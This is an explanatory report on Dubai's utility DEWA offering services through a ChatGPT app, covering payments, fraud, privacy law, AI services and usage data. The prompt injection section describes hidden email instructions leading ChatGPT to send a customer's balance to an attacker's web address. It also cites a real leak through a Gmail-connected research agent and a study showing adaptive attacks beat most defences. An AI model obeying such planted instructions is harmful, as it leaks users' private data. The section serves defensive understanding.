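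Paying the bill inside ChatGPT is further off. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It lets OpenAI's agents buy things without seeing the user's card details, because the card network supplies an encrypted payment token in place of the card number. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), it was limited at first to Dots and to subscribers in the United States on Pro, a more expensive plan. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, and approves them with a fingerprint or face check, as Al Bayan's *وداعاً لإدخال بيانات البطاقة.. "تشات جي.بي.تي" يدفع نيابة عنك* (2026) explained to readers in the UAE.

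Those readers can't use the wallet yet because it requires an eligible American card and a subscription in the United States. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that OpenAI began adding Plus subscribers in early December, but still only in the United States. Apetrei (2026) specified in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* that the expansion covers consumer and small-business cards that American Express itself issues in the United States.

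An American who owns a flat in Dubai might meet all these conditions and want the agent to pay the electricity bill. The agent would have to log in to DEWA, and DEWA would have to allow it on the website and accept a payment made by software. DEWA has not announced support for any of this.

OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within limits on spending, category and time, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). DEWA's customers can already do something similar without AI. Partner banks can deduct the bill automatically every month. The Dubai Now government app can pay it on a chosen date if it is no higher than an amount the customer has authorised, so the app doesn't automatically pay an unexpectedly large bill. A Dot would have to do more to be worth using, such as find out why the bill was high.

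### Fake bills and fake apps

A fake demand for payment from DEWA is easy to believe because nearly every household expects a bill each month, the amount changes with the weather, and customers know that DEWA can disconnect them if they don't pay. DEWA warns on its EasyPay page that any unofficial party claiming to represent it is "probably fraudulent", and that it isn't responsible for payments made outside its official channels.

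EasyPay could make such a message more convincing. If anyone with a contract account number can look up the amount due without logging in, a fraudster could quote the exact balance in a fake bill. The website already has this weakness, but an app that shows the balance for a typed account number would offer another way to exploit it. Limiting how many numbers each user can look up in a day would help against bulk lookups.

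The most obvious fraud inside ChatGPT would be a fake DEWA app that asks for card details or sends customers to a false payment page. OpenAI's checks on publishers, described earlier, should keep most of these out of the directory. A fraudster could try to persuade customers to add an unreviewed app themselves, but customers would have to switch on developer mode first, and few would do that to pay an electricity bill.

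Sending customers a false link is much less work. A text message could invite them to "pay your DEWA bill in ChatGPT" and take them to a copy of DEWA's login page. OpenAI can't prevent this by checking publishers, because the victim never opens the directory. Account linking keeps the password away from ChatGPT, but it doesn't prevent this either, because customers who are used to a login page opening in the middle of a chat may type their password into a false one.

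DEWA could add to the problem by putting a link to the app in every electronic bill, because customers would learn to expect such links. It could instead tell them to open ChatGPT and search for the app by name. Fewer customers would do so, but those who did would be harder to fool with a fake link.

Another version of this fraud needs no fake page. EasyPay accepts payments for other people's accounts, so a fraudster could send a genuine DEWA link with their own account number. The victim would log in to the real website and pay the fraudster's bill. The web address and OAuth's security features would all be genuine. Only the account number on the payment page would be wrong, and few people know their own by heart. This fraud is probably rare because the fraudster can gain no more than they owe DEWA.

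The most useful rule for customers is never to type a card number, password or one-time code into the chat. OpenAI forbids apps from collecting any of these, so a request for one is a sign that something is wrong, even if the app looks official. Customers should also check that the payment page is on dewa.gov.ae and that the account number matches the one on an old bill. After paying, confirming the payment in DEWA's own app is safer than relying on an emailed receipt, which a fraudster can fake.

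DEWA warns customers to trust only the channels listed on its website or smart app, but the list it published in April didn't include ChatGPT. A customer who followed that advice might reasonably conclude that DEWA's real ChatGPT app was fake. DEWA could fix this by adding the app to the list, with a link to the app's directory page and a sentence on where the payment takes place.

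## Where the customer's data goes and which rules cover it

A customer who asks ChatGPT for a DEWA balance leaves data with two organisations. OpenAI keeps the amount with the rest of the conversation, normally until the customer deletes the conversation, and DEWA receives a request it can record. OpenAI has published detailed rules on how it handles this data, but DEWA has published very little. It is also uncertain which law protects the customer, because DEWA is both a government authority and a listed company.

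### What ChatGPT and DEWA send each other

For a balance enquiry, ChatGPT only needs to send the name of the tool and its inputs, along with either proof of sign-in or the account number the customer typed. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* lists other data an app may receive, including relevant parts of the conversation and, if Memory is on, relevant facts that ChatGPT has remembered about the customer. An app may also get the customer's IP address, device or browser details, language, time zone and approximate location. Not every app gets all of this, and DEWA has not said what its app receives.

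ChatGPT can get a more precise location if the customer turns on its location-sharing feature. If DEWA's app can use that location, finding the nearest car charger would be much easier.

In the earlier example, DEWA returned two amounts, two due dates and labels for the apartment and the shop. OpenAI receives all of this, even any part that DEWA marks for ChatGPT's software and hides from the model. DEWA can therefore protect customers best by leaving out whatever the answer doesn't need, such as a name, an address or a full account number. But if the customer typed the account number, it is already in the chat.

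| Data | Who holds it | How long | Training and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's question and ChatGPT's answer | OpenAI | Until the customer deletes the chat, then normally up to 30 days | Training unless the customer opts out; memory if it is on |
| The request to DEWA's server | DEWA, if it keeps a log | DEWA has not said | DEWA has not said |
| The amounts DEWA returns | OpenAI, where the chat retains them | Same as the chat | Possible, but OpenAI excludes some app data |
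| A memory based on the bill | OpenAI | Until the customer deletes it | ChatGPT may use it in later chats |
| The bill itself | DEWA | DEWA has not said | Deleting the chat has no effect on it |

### Settings that change what OpenAI keeps and uses

OpenAI may train its models on conversations from personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts unless the customer turns off "Improve the model for everyone", according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Some apps have extra restrictions that keep their data out of training, but OpenAI has not said whether DEWA's is one of them, so customers who leave the setting on cannot rule out that OpenAI will use their balance. A later model is unlikely to repeat one household's bill, but leaving the setting on doesn't benefit the customer.

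If a customer gives a thumbs-down to a response showing the wrong balance, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even if the customer has opted out of training. Voice mode has its own training control, so a driver who asks for chargers aloud may want to check both that and the general training setting.

Memory and training have separate settings, and turning one off doesn't turn off the other, so ChatGPT can still remember a bill when training is off. Where the feature is available, ChatGPT can also use information from connected apps to suggest questions before the customer types anything. The customer can turn this off under "Suggested prompts".

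The most private way to check a balance in ChatGPT is probably a temporary chat. The customer chooses whether to personalise the chat before it begins, and a personalised temporary chat can use plugins. The chat doesn't appear in the history, create memories or contribute to training, but DEWA still receives the request, and OpenAI may keep a copy of the chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

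By default, OpenAI doesn't train on conversations in Business, Enterprise and Edu workspaces. This default covers a property company that checks its DEWA accounts in one of these workspaces, but not an employee who checks them from a personal ChatGPT account. Authorised administrators of some Enterprise and Edu workspaces can see requests to apps and related information from the responses, so an employee might prefer not to check an overdue household bill through their employer's workspace.

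### What disconnecting the app leaves behind

Disconnecting the app stops ChatGPT from getting new data through that connection, but leaves old chats, saved files and memories in place. To remove a balance that ChatGPT has already fetched, the customer has to delete the conversation, as OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT* explains. Archiving the conversation only hides it. The customer must delete any memory of the bill separately.

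If the customer uploaded a PDF of a bill, ChatGPT may have saved it in the Library or Space, where it remains after the chat is deleted. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives a 30-day limit for permanently deleting a chat, with exceptions for security, legal obligations and data that OpenAI has already separated from the customer's identity. The legal exception applied in 2025, when a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats, including some that users had deleted, in a lawsuit brought by The New York Times.

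### What DEWA tells customers about privacy

OpenAI requires app owners to request only the information their apps need and to provide a clear privacy policy. When a customer connects an app, OpenAI shows the types of data it may share and lets the customer review the app's policy. The connection screen is therefore the best place to check which DEWA policy covers the ChatGPT app.

DEWA's general privacy policies for its smartphone app and website don't mention ChatGPT or other AI platforms in the copies reviewed here. The app's *Privacy & Security Policy*, in a copy from September 2025, covers location, contacts and the microphone, which Rammas uses. The website version, in a copy from two days before the ChatGPT launch, covers cookies and internet addresses. DEWA may have changed these policies since or written a separate one for the new app.

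DEWA also promises in its website policy to keep the information it collects confidential unless the law requires disclosure or DEWA needs to protect its rights or property. If this promise covers bills, neither exception allows DEWA to send a customer's balance to OpenAI. DEWA could reasonably treat the customer's request as permission, but it would be better to state this in the policy.

Digital DEWA, a DEWA subsidiary, has published a much fuller *Privacy Notice*, which sets out who may receive personal information and how people can have it corrected or erased. The company commits to storing the data on systems in the UAE and following the law if it has to send any abroad. It gives the address of a privacy officer, who should reply within a month. But the notice covers Digital DEWA's own website, business partners and job applicants, so an electricity customer can't rely on it for a balance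 enquiry in ChatGPT.

### OpenAI's storage in the UAE

In October 2025, OpenAI began offering data storage in the UAE to eligible API customers (developers who pay to use OpenAI's models in their own software) and to new Enterprise and Edu workspaces, according to its *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025). Consumer accounts such as Free and Plus don't get this guarantee, so data about a household's DEWA balance may leave the country.

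Even an Enterprise workspace that stores its data in the UAE is only partly protected. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* explains that once ChatGPT sends information to an app, the app owner's terms apply. This may matter little for DEWA, since a Dubai utility could well keep its data in the UAE anyway, but DEWA has not said where its MCP server runs.

Eligible workspaces can also have the model run on processors in the UAE. In August 2026, workspaces that chose this option had to use the older GPT-5.2 model and could not use ChatGPT Work. Some other processing, such as routing requests, could still happen abroad.

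### The federal data law and DEWA's double status

The UAE's main privacy law, Federal Decree-Law 45 of 2021, took effect in January 2022. It generally prohibits processing personal data without the person's consent, with several exceptions, including processing needed to perform a contract with that person. It also limits the data processed to what the purpose requires. An individual's electricity bill is personal data under this law, but a company's usually isn't.

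It is harder to say whether the law binds DEWA. The UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021) excludes "government data" and "governmental entities" that control or process personal data, but its list of definitions includes neither term. The law does set out duties for an "establishment", which it defines to include companies that the federal government or a local government wholly or partly owns.

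The law can be read as covering DEWA, because DEWA is a public joint stock company with a government shareholder and therefore an establishment. The law firm Al Tamimi & Company concluded that the law seems to cover government companies, though it wasn't writing about DEWA. The law can also be read as excluding DEWA, because DEWA is an authority that supplies power and water on behalf of Dubai's government. The legal information service DataGuidance says the exclusion covers "public entities", a term broad enough to include DEWA.

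The first reading seems somewhat stronger because the definition expressly includes companies with government shareholders. Selling shares to the public also makes DEWA look more like a company than a government department. But DEWA claims to be the first government entity in ChatGPT, and it would be awkward for it to argue in a privacy case that it isn't one.

If the law does apply, the customer's consent is probably the best legal basis for the app. It would be difficult for DEWA to argue that the transfer is necessary to perform the electricity contract, because it can answer a balance enquiry on its own website without sending anything to OpenAI. Consent must be specific and clear, and customers must be able to withdraw it easily. Connecting the app after seeing what it shares could meet that test.

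Relying on consent works only if the person who connects the app is the account holder. If the app accepts a typed account number without a login, a former flatmate could look up the balance, and DEWA would send it to OpenAI without the account holder's consent. Account linking would give DEWA much better evidence of consent.

According to Al Tamimi, the law also lets a company send data abroad if the destination country is approved, a contract imposes the UAE's requirements, or the person gives express consent, among other options. Before processing people's data, the company must tell them which third parties will receive it and how the company will protect transfers abroad. The pre-launch copies of DEWA's general policies would not have been enough for the ChatGPT app.

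OpenAI may have duties of its own whichever reading is right. The law covers organisations abroad that process the data of people in the UAE, and its exclusion for government bodies doesn't apply to a private American company. OpenAI could still argue that a DEWA bill is government data, but that argument would be weak once the amount is in a customer's private chat history.

None of this gives customers much practical protection yet. As of June 2026, the government had still not issued the detailed regulations under the law, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). Companies will have six months to comply once it does. The UAE Data Office, which was supposed to enforce the law, never became fully operational. On 14 June the government announced that a new federal authority for AI and data would absorb the office, and Morgan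 Lewis expects that authority to finish the regulations.

### Dubai's own rules

The Government of Dubai's *Law No. (26) of 2015 Regulating Data Dissemination and Exchange* deals mainly with how public bodies classify, publish and exchange data. It covers every "local government entity", a term that includes authorities and public corporations affiliated to the government. It covers private companies only if the body that supervises the law selects them. DEWA has the law on its own website, which suggests that it considers the law relevant.

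Article 13 is the most important provision for customers. It requires organisations under the law to protect the confidentiality and privacy of "legally protected customer data" when they publish or exchange data. Article 15 allows data about Dubai to be used only for its intended purposes. It also makes that data a government asset, which gives some support to the argument that DEWA's records are government data and so outside the federal law.

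The Dubai law doesn't give customers the right to see, correct or delete their personal data. It is also unclear whether a balance enquiry counts as an "exchange" under the law, which uses that term mostly for data passed between public bodies and other selected organisations. A list of charger locations fits the law much better, because DEWA could publish that data openly.

Dubai's security rules are more demanding. The Dubai Electronic Security Centre, a government agency, issues an Information Security Regulation that Dubai government entities must follow. Mid-East.Info reported that it also covers contractors and authorised third parties who handle government information or systems. Kiteworks' *Compliance Support for Dubai Government Information Security Regulation* describes 13 areas in version 3.1, including access controls, incident response and cloud security. If DEWA has to follow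 these rules, an outside firm running its MCP server probably would too.

The centre has other standards that also cover "semi-government" entities, which avoids part of the problem with DEWA's status. One is for cloud companies, which must comply with it before serving such bodies, according to Salesforce's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Standard*. Another covers industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as power plants, according to the IEA's *Dubai Electronic Security Center (DESC) Industrial Control Systems (Operational Technology) Standard* (2025).

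| Rules | If DEWA counts as a government entity | If DEWA counts as a company |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Decree-Law 45 of 2021 | Excludes DEWA | Covers DEWA |
| Dubai Law 26 of 2015 | Covers DEWA | Covers DEWA only if the supervising body selects it |
| Information Security Regulation | Binds DEWA | Unclear |
| Cloud security standard | Binds DEWA's cloud providers | Binds them if DEWA is semi-government |

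It is less clear whether the cloud standard applies to OpenAI through this app. OpenAI would be DEWA's cloud provider if DEWA bought a ChatGPT service to answer its customers. In the Apps Directory, however, the customer uses OpenAI's service and DEWA supplies the data. A regulator could decide that the standard doesn't apply because OpenAI is the customer's provider, or that it does because DEWA is using ChatGPT to deliver a government service. DEWA's press release supports the second view, since it describes delivering services "through global platforms".

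### Prompt injection

A language model reads its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it can't always tell them apart. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by putting instructions in an email, web page or document, which the model may follow as if they came from the user.

Suppose a customer has connected both DEWA and an email account, and asks ChatGPT to find messages about the apartment and check what is due. An attacker has hidden instructions in one message for the model to look up the DEWA balance and add it to a web address the attacker owns. If the model follows them and opens the address, the attacker gets the balance. DEWA's server would have worked correctly, because it received a valid request from an authorised customer.

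The attack needs private data, text from an outsider, and a way to send the data out. A DEWA app on its own mainly provides the private data. Its results should be amounts, dates and locations from DEWA's systems, which leaves an attacker few places to hide instructions. The danger increases when the customer connects other services or lets ChatGPT search the web in the same conversation.

Researchers at the security company Radware demonstrated a leak of this kind in September 2025. They sent an email with hidden instructions to a Gmail account connected to ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. When the user asked the agent to go through the inbox, it sent personal information to a server the researchers controlled. OpenAI had fixed the flaw before Radware published its findings.

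Blocking one attack doesn't remove the underlying weakness. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety rules). Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most had originally seemed almost unbeatable. These results don't give a success rate for today's ChatGPT, and neither study tested the DEWA app.

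OpenAI's defences include limits on what ChatGPT can do without asking the user. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an approval card that shows the app and the proposed action. Actions such as purchases, changes to account settings and sharing sensitive financial information may need more review, and ChatGPT may refuse some requests without offering the user a choice. OpenAI also labels some sensitive features "Elevated Risk" and restricts web access when ChatGPT uses certain connected sources. Its Lockdown Mode can disable external web search, which removes one way for data to get out.

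These measures protect a customer's balance less than the account itself, because the default setting probably lets ChatGPT look up the balance without asking. For a customer who checks one bill a month, "Always ask" would add only one tap a month.

A tool that can only read a balance still carries much less risk than one that can change an account. A successful attack on the read-only tool can reveal what a household owes and when payment is due. If the tool can change account details, an attacker might replace the customer's email address, receive their bills and perhaps use the new address to reset a password. A tool that can close accounts could even leave a home without electricity. DEWA can limit this risk by giving ChatGPT permission only to read bills and having its own server reject all other requests. Customers could still start a change in ChatGPT and then confirm it on DEWA's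 login page.

### DEWA's governance, security and privacy framework

This distinction will matter more if DEWA adds services that change accounts. In February DEWA promised to introduce new services in line with its "governance, security and privacy framework", but it didn't describe the framework or link to it. In July it said its Agent Development Kit, which its teams use to build AI agents, follows governance, security and privacy frameworks. It again gave no details, and that announcement was about DEWA's own platforms.

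The most specific evidence is from 2020, when DEWA assessed 13 uses of AI against ethical guidelines from Smart Dubai, a government technology office. Its average compliance score was 89.95%, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA) Adopts Smart Dubai's Ethical AI Toolkit*. DEWA therefore had a way to review AI projects before ChatGPT existed, but a score from 2020 can't show how DEWA protects a bill that it sends to OpenAI, or whether it tested the app against prompt injection.

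DEWA could answer most of the open questions in a page or two without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Customers need to know whether the app requires a login, what it sends to OpenAI, how long DEWA keeps the requests, and whether ChatGPT can change anything on their accounts.

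## DEWA's other AI services and the evidence of use

Years before DEWA put an app in ChatGPT, it had a virtual assistant that could look up a bill and take a payment. Customers don't see much of its newer AI software, which checks documents and approves plans. DEWA has published figures on how often people use the assistant and how much time the newer software saves, but its main 2026 announcements about AI and digital services don't include the number of people who use the ChatGPT app.

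### Rammas before ChatGPT

DEWA launched Rammas in the first quarter of 2017 to answer questions in Arabic and English. By 2019 it had connected Rammas to its SAP business software, so customers could ask about and pay bills, and contractors could request new connections, Emirates 24|7 reported. In December 2020 DEWA added EasyPay and let builders track their applications, according to the Dubai Media Office. Bill enquiries by chat were therefore an established service by February 2026, and only their availability inside ChatGPT was new.

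DEWA had also extended Rammas beyond its website and smartphone app to Facebook, WhatsApp, Amazon's Alexa, Google's voice assistant and the robots that serve customers.

### An OpenAI model inside DEWA's website

In February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, DEWA announced that it would use the technology with support from Microsoft. It planned to do so through Moro Hub, a subsidiary of Digital DEWA, according to the Dubai Media Office's *DEWA to enrich its services with ChatGPT technology*. The Dubai Media Office's *DEWA initiates pilot use of ChatGPT to enhance the capabilities of Rammas* reported that a pilot began in April inside Rammas on DEWA's website. Here too, DEWA called itself the first utility in the world to do so.

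The 2023 pilot and the 2026 app are easy to confuse because DEWA describes both as using ChatGPT. In 2023 DEWA added an OpenAI model to its own assistant, Rammas. Customers still went to DEWA's website and typed their questions to Rammas, and the model helped write the replies. In 2026 DEWA put its services inside ChatGPT itself, so customers talk to ChatGPT and DEWA only supplies data.

| | Rammas with an OpenAI model | DEWA's app in ChatGPT |
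|---|---|---|
| Where the customer asks | DEWA's website or another Rammas channel | ChatGPT |
| Who chooses the model | DEWA and its suppliers | OpenAI, or the customer on some plans |
| Who decides when to look something up | DEWA, through the way it sets up Rammas | ChatGPT's model, guided by DEWA's tool descriptions |
| What DEWA can record | The whole conversation | The requests that ChatGPT sends |
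| Who pays for the model | Presumably DEWA | OpenAI, or the customer through a subscription |

DEWA gave up a good deal of control by offering services inside ChatGPT. It can read a Rammas conversation and correct the instructions after a wrong answer, but if ChatGPT misreports a balance, DEWA may see only a normal request and a correct reply from its own server.

In return, DEWA gets newer models without having to install them. In July 2026 DEWA said Rammas was using GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI had introduced in May 2024. (DEWA gave its release date as February 2025, which may be when Rammas adopted it.) ChatGPT's free users have since moved to GPT-6 Luna, so the app probably uses a much more capable model than Rammas does. But Rammas takes its answers from DEWA's website, which should matter more than the model's ability for questions about opening hours.

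### The 2025 roadmap

In March 2025 DEWA launched a plan to become the world's first "AI-native" utility, meaning one that uses AI in all its core operations. Most of the examples in the Dubai Media Office's *DEWA announces roadmap to becoming world's first AI-native utility* were tools for staff. They included AI features in the employees' online services portal and Rammas at Work, an internal version of the assistant used in areas such as billing, human resources and legal affairs.

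The announcement didn't mention services inside other companies' chatbots, and OpenAI didn't introduce ChatGPT apps until October. The plan was mainly about DEWA's own operations, and DEWA added the app later.

It isn't clear how anyone would know when DEWA had reached its goal of becoming the world's first AI-native utility. DEWA (2026) said it already was one in the headline of a June 2026 press release, but in December Al Tayer again described this as something DEWA wanted to become.

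### From 16 agentic services to 21

The UAE government wants half of its sectors and services to use agentic AI within two years, and DEWA's latest push followed that target. By the end of September 2026, DEWA had converted 16 of its 21 services (76%) in under 90 days, according to Emarat Al Youm's *«ديوا» تحول 16 خدمة إلى الذكاء الاصطناعي ذاتي التنفيذ* (2026). An application to have electricity and water switched on now took two minutes, and settling payments took 12. The two minutes cover only the application, not the wait for supply to start, which presumably matters more to a new tenant.

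DEWA announced on 3 December that it had converted the other five. It said these took a further 30 days, but 65 days had passed since the September announcement, so it may have started late or finished some weeks before announcing it.

"All 21" counts services that use some agentic software, though employees may still do part of the work. For water-related building certificates, for example, the agent checks whether the documents are complete and passes its comments to an employee, who finishes the job. DEWA says this cuts the time spent reviewing documents by up to 67%.

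### How the refund software works

In the refund service, an AI agent checks the documents a customer attaches to a request and compares the proof of payment with DEWA's records. DEWA says this helps cut the number of requests that don't meet the requirements by 63%, Al Bayan reported.

This could be very good for customers. If the agent detects a missing receipt while someone is filling in the form, the customer can add it immediately and avoid a rejection days later. But the number of incomplete requests could also fall because fewer people asked for refunds, or because the agent accepts documents that an employee would have rejected. DEWA didn't publish the total number of requests, how often the agent makes a mistake, or the number of incomplete requests before the change. A fall from 1,000 incomplete requests a month to 370 would matter much more than a fall from 30 to 11.

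DEWA has given more detail about refunds of security deposits, which customers leave with it while they have an account. In February 2026, DEWA (2026) described a system that refunds up to 4,000 dirhams without staff involvement. It verifies the request and instructs the bank to send the money to the customer's account. Refunds of this size make up about 90% of deposit refund requests, and the average refund time had fallen from about four days to 30 minutes. By April it was down to eight minutes, according to Emirates 24|7's *DEWA cuts security deposit refunds to 8 minutes with zero human intervention* (2026).

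This comparison at least has a baseline, and the improvement is large. But all of the improvement came before the agentic conversion began in the summer, so it isn't evidence that the newer agents save time. DEWA hasn't said how the December agent fits with this earlier system. It may handle refunds that the automatic route can't, such as larger ones or those that need extra proof.

### Certificates for infrastructure projects

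A no-objection certificate confirms that DEWA doesn't object to planned work, such as a road that would cross its cables or water pipes. Part of the process is approving the project's plans. DEWA says its software has reduced this approval to a single step, cutting the time it takes by 95% and saving more than 4,700 working hours a year.

The hours are equivalent to two or three full-time employees. If both figures describe the same work, staff used to spend about 4,950 hours a year approving plans and now spend about 250. The effect on safety depends on the number of plans, which DEWA hasn't given. With 500 plans a year, the average time per plan would have fallen from about ten hours to half an hour, which leaves an engineer some time to look at each one. With 5,000, it would have fallen from about an hour to three minutes, and the engineer could do little more than accept the software's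 answer.

The error rate matters more here than for refunds. DEWA can usually correct a wrong refund afterwards, but if it wrongly approves a plan, a contractor may dig through a high-voltage cable. DEWA could test the software on old plans that its engineers had already assessed, including rejected ones, and count how many bad plans the software approved. It may well have done this, but it hasn't published any results.

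### Whether ChatGPT can reach these services

DEWA has not announced a way to request a refund or a no-objection certificate through its ChatGPT app. Neither was on the February list of services, and the December announcement didn't mention ChatGPT. The directory entry includes the words "Explore DEWA services", so the app may describe these services or link to them, but a link would only take the customer to DEWA's website.

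Handling the whole refund process in ChatGPT would be awkward because the customer would have to supply documents and a bank account number, and an attacker who could change that number could steal the money. OpenAI's ban on apps that transfer money might also be an obstacle. It would be much easier to let customers check the progress of a refund they had requested elsewhere, since that needs only a tool that reads data.

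Infrastructure certificates are also a poor fit for ChatGPT, because the applicants are consultants and contractors who submit technical drawings, and DEWA already has a programme to help them get approval on the first attempt. Rammas has let them track applications since 2020, so they may not need ChatGPT to check whether a certificate is ready.

### How much people use Rammas

Rammas answered more than 7 million enquiries between its launch and the end of April 2023, when the ChatGPT pilot was just starting. In January 2026, DEWA (2026) reported more than 1.6 million enquiries for 2025 and 12.7 million since launch. DEWA has about 1.3 million customer accounts, so Rammas answered a little over one enquiry per account in 2025. DEWA doesn't explain whether an enquiry is a single message or a whole conversation, so the number of people who used Rammas is unknown.

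The figures also contradict each other. In January 2025, DEWA (2025) reported 2 million enquiries for 2024, 10% more than in 2023, and a total of 10.6 million. In August, DEWA (2025) repeated the 2 million figure but put the total at the end of 2024 at 11.4 million. In February 2026, DEWA said that Rammas' responses had risen by 10% in 2025, but the 1.6 million figure it gave in the same paragraph is 20% lower than the 2 million reported for 2024.

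The 10.6 million total seems more accurate than the 11.4 million one because it fits the earlier counts. Rammas had answered 6.8 million enquiries by the end of 2022, according to the Dubai Media Office's *DEWA's virtual employee*. Adding about 1.8 million for 2023 and 2 million for 2024 gives 10.6 million. Subtracting that from the 12.7 million at the end of 2025 leaves 2.1 million for the year, which is close to what the 10% rise implies but far from 1.6 million. Starting from 11.4 million leaves only 1.3 million. DEWA may have changed how it counts, or someone may have copied an old percentage into a new press release. It is unclear whether people used Rammas more or less in 2025.

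It is also hard to tell how much the OpenAI model helped. Use of Rammas rose in 2023 and 2024, from roughly 1.4 million enquiries a year between late 2020 and the end of 2022, but the number of customers was also growing and ChatGPT was making people more used to chatbots. Customer satisfaction with Rammas was 95% in the first half of 2024, according to the Dubai Media Office, but satisfied customers may still have received wrong answers.

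Enquiries to Rammas might have dropped if many customers had switched to the ChatGPT app in 2026, but DEWA's total is too imprecise to show whether this happened. The total was "more than 13 million" by mid-June, at least 300,000 above the figure for the end of 2025. At the 2025 rate of 1.6 million a year, it would have been about 13.4 million, which DEWA would also round down to 13 million.

### No published figure for the ChatGPT app

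DEWA did not say how many people use its ChatGPT app on several occasions when it could have. In June 2026 it listed the app among its achievements and gave the number of enquiries to Rammas, but no number for ChatGPT. In August, *AI and digital transformation* (Al Tayer, 2026) cited Rammas and the faster deposit refunds as results of DEWA's work but did not mention the app. Al Tayer also told Al Bayan that month which services customers request most and named the website and smartphone app as ways to pay, again without mentioning ChatGPT.

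A usage figure might still exist in a stock-exchange filing. DEWA has sent the exchange usage statistics before, such as the 6.3 million digital transactions in six months that it reported in a press release (DEWA, 2023). DEWA must also have some idea of the number, because its server receives a request whenever ChatGPT calls one of its tools.

DEWA publishes many favourable statistics, so it would probably have publicised a large number of ChatGPT users. The lack of a published figure is modest evidence that use has been low, though DEWA may prefer to wait for a full year of data or may not want to draw attention away from its own app.

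### Customers were already digital

DEWA's figures for digital transactions cover the periods before and after the launch. The numbers below come from the Dubai Media Office for 2024, Emirates 24|7's *DEWA powers more than 7.2 million digital transactions in H1* (2025), and Aletihad for 2026. DEWA gives most transaction counts as "more than" or "over" the amount shown, so the counts for each channel don't always add up to the total.

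| First half of | Website | Smartphone app | Partners' platforms | Total | Digital adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.1 million | 2.2 million | 3.3 million | 6.7 million | 99.2% |
| 2025 | 1.1 million | 2.6 million | 3.5 million | 7.2 million | 99.5% |
| 2026 | 1.2 million | 2.8 million | 3.4 million | 7.4 million | 99.5% |

The table has no separate column for ChatGPT. For 2026 the three channels account for at least 7.4 million transactions, and the total is presumably below 7.5 million, since DEWA would otherwise have reported the higher number. That would leave fewer than 100,000 transactions for any channel that DEWA counted separately. DEWA could have included ChatGPT under partners' platforms, but the figure in that column fell. DEWA may also not count a balance enquiry as a transaction, in which case the app could be popular without affecting this table.

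The total grew by about 3% from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number of customer accounts grew by more than 5%. Transactions per account therefore fell slightly, from about 5.6 to 5.5, based on each year's end-of-March account numbers. These figures show no sign that the app led customers to do more business with DEWA, though an app that mostly gives out information wouldn't necessarily have that effect.

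The app could have had even less effect on the adoption rate. DEWA doesn't define the rate in these announcements, but it is probably the share of transactions that customers complete digitally. If so, 7.4 million digital transactions at 99.5% would mean only about 37,000 non-digital ones in six months, or roughly 200 a day. Converting all of them would have raised the digital total by half a percent. The rate was also 99.5% a year earlier, before the app existed.

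So DEWA's app in ChatGPT can mostly move customers from one digital channel to another. Someone who would have checked a balance in DEWA's smartphone app checks it in ChatGPT instead. This may be more convenient, especially for people who already have ChatGPT open, but use of the smartphone app has been growing quickly without ChatGPT. It handled 600,000 more transactions in the first half of 2026 than in the same period two years earlier.

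Al Tayer said electric car charging was the most requested group of services in August, and that billing and payment were also in heavy demand. The ChatGPT app covers both subjects, which is a point in its favour. But drivers' requests included opening a charging account, and the app's advertised services only help them find a charger.

### What would show a benefit

The app could probably save DEWA the most money by reducing phone calls. Calls to ask about a bill may not count as transactions, so there could be many of them despite the 99.5% adoption rate. People who like chatbots may have avoided the phone anyway, so fewer calls from app users wouldn't be enough to show that the app reduced calls. DEWA could instead tell a random 100,000 customers about the app and compare their calls with those of another 100,000 it hadn't told. If the first group made 19,400 calls over the next few months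 and the second made 20,000, the app would have prevented about 600.

Time per task is easier to measure. DEWA could ask volunteers to find their balance in ChatGPT, in Rammas and in its own app, and time each attempt from opening the program to seeing the right amount. The times should include signing in and any failed attempts. ChatGPT would probably be slowest the first time, when volunteers have to find and connect DEWA's service, and could be faster after that.

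DEWA would also need to check whether ChatGPT's answers were right, because a quick answer doesn't help a customer if it leads them to pay the wrong account. DEWA's server logs wouldn't show errors in the answers, so testers would have to compare what ChatGPT wrote with the bills.

Offering more languages may be the app's best chance of helping people whom DEWA now serves poorly. Rammas works in Arabic and English, but many people in Dubai are more comfortable in Hindi, Urdu, Malayalam or Tagalog, and ChatGPT can converse in all four. DEWA could count the customers who ask for a balance through ChatGPT after a year without using its website or smartphone app, and survey them about the language they used. Even a few thousand such customers would be better evidence of a benefit than a million enquiries from people who used to check their bills another way.

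## The claim to be first, and what other governments and utilities have done

DEWA was probably the first government body and the first utility with an app in ChatGPT's directory. In its press release, DEWA made the broader claim that it was the first of either kind to offer services "through AI platforms". That is true only if "services" and "AI platforms" are both defined narrowly. Few others seem to have copied DEWA since. Most governments that launched AI services for the public in 2026 put them on their own websites and apps.

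### What DEWA claimed, and how often

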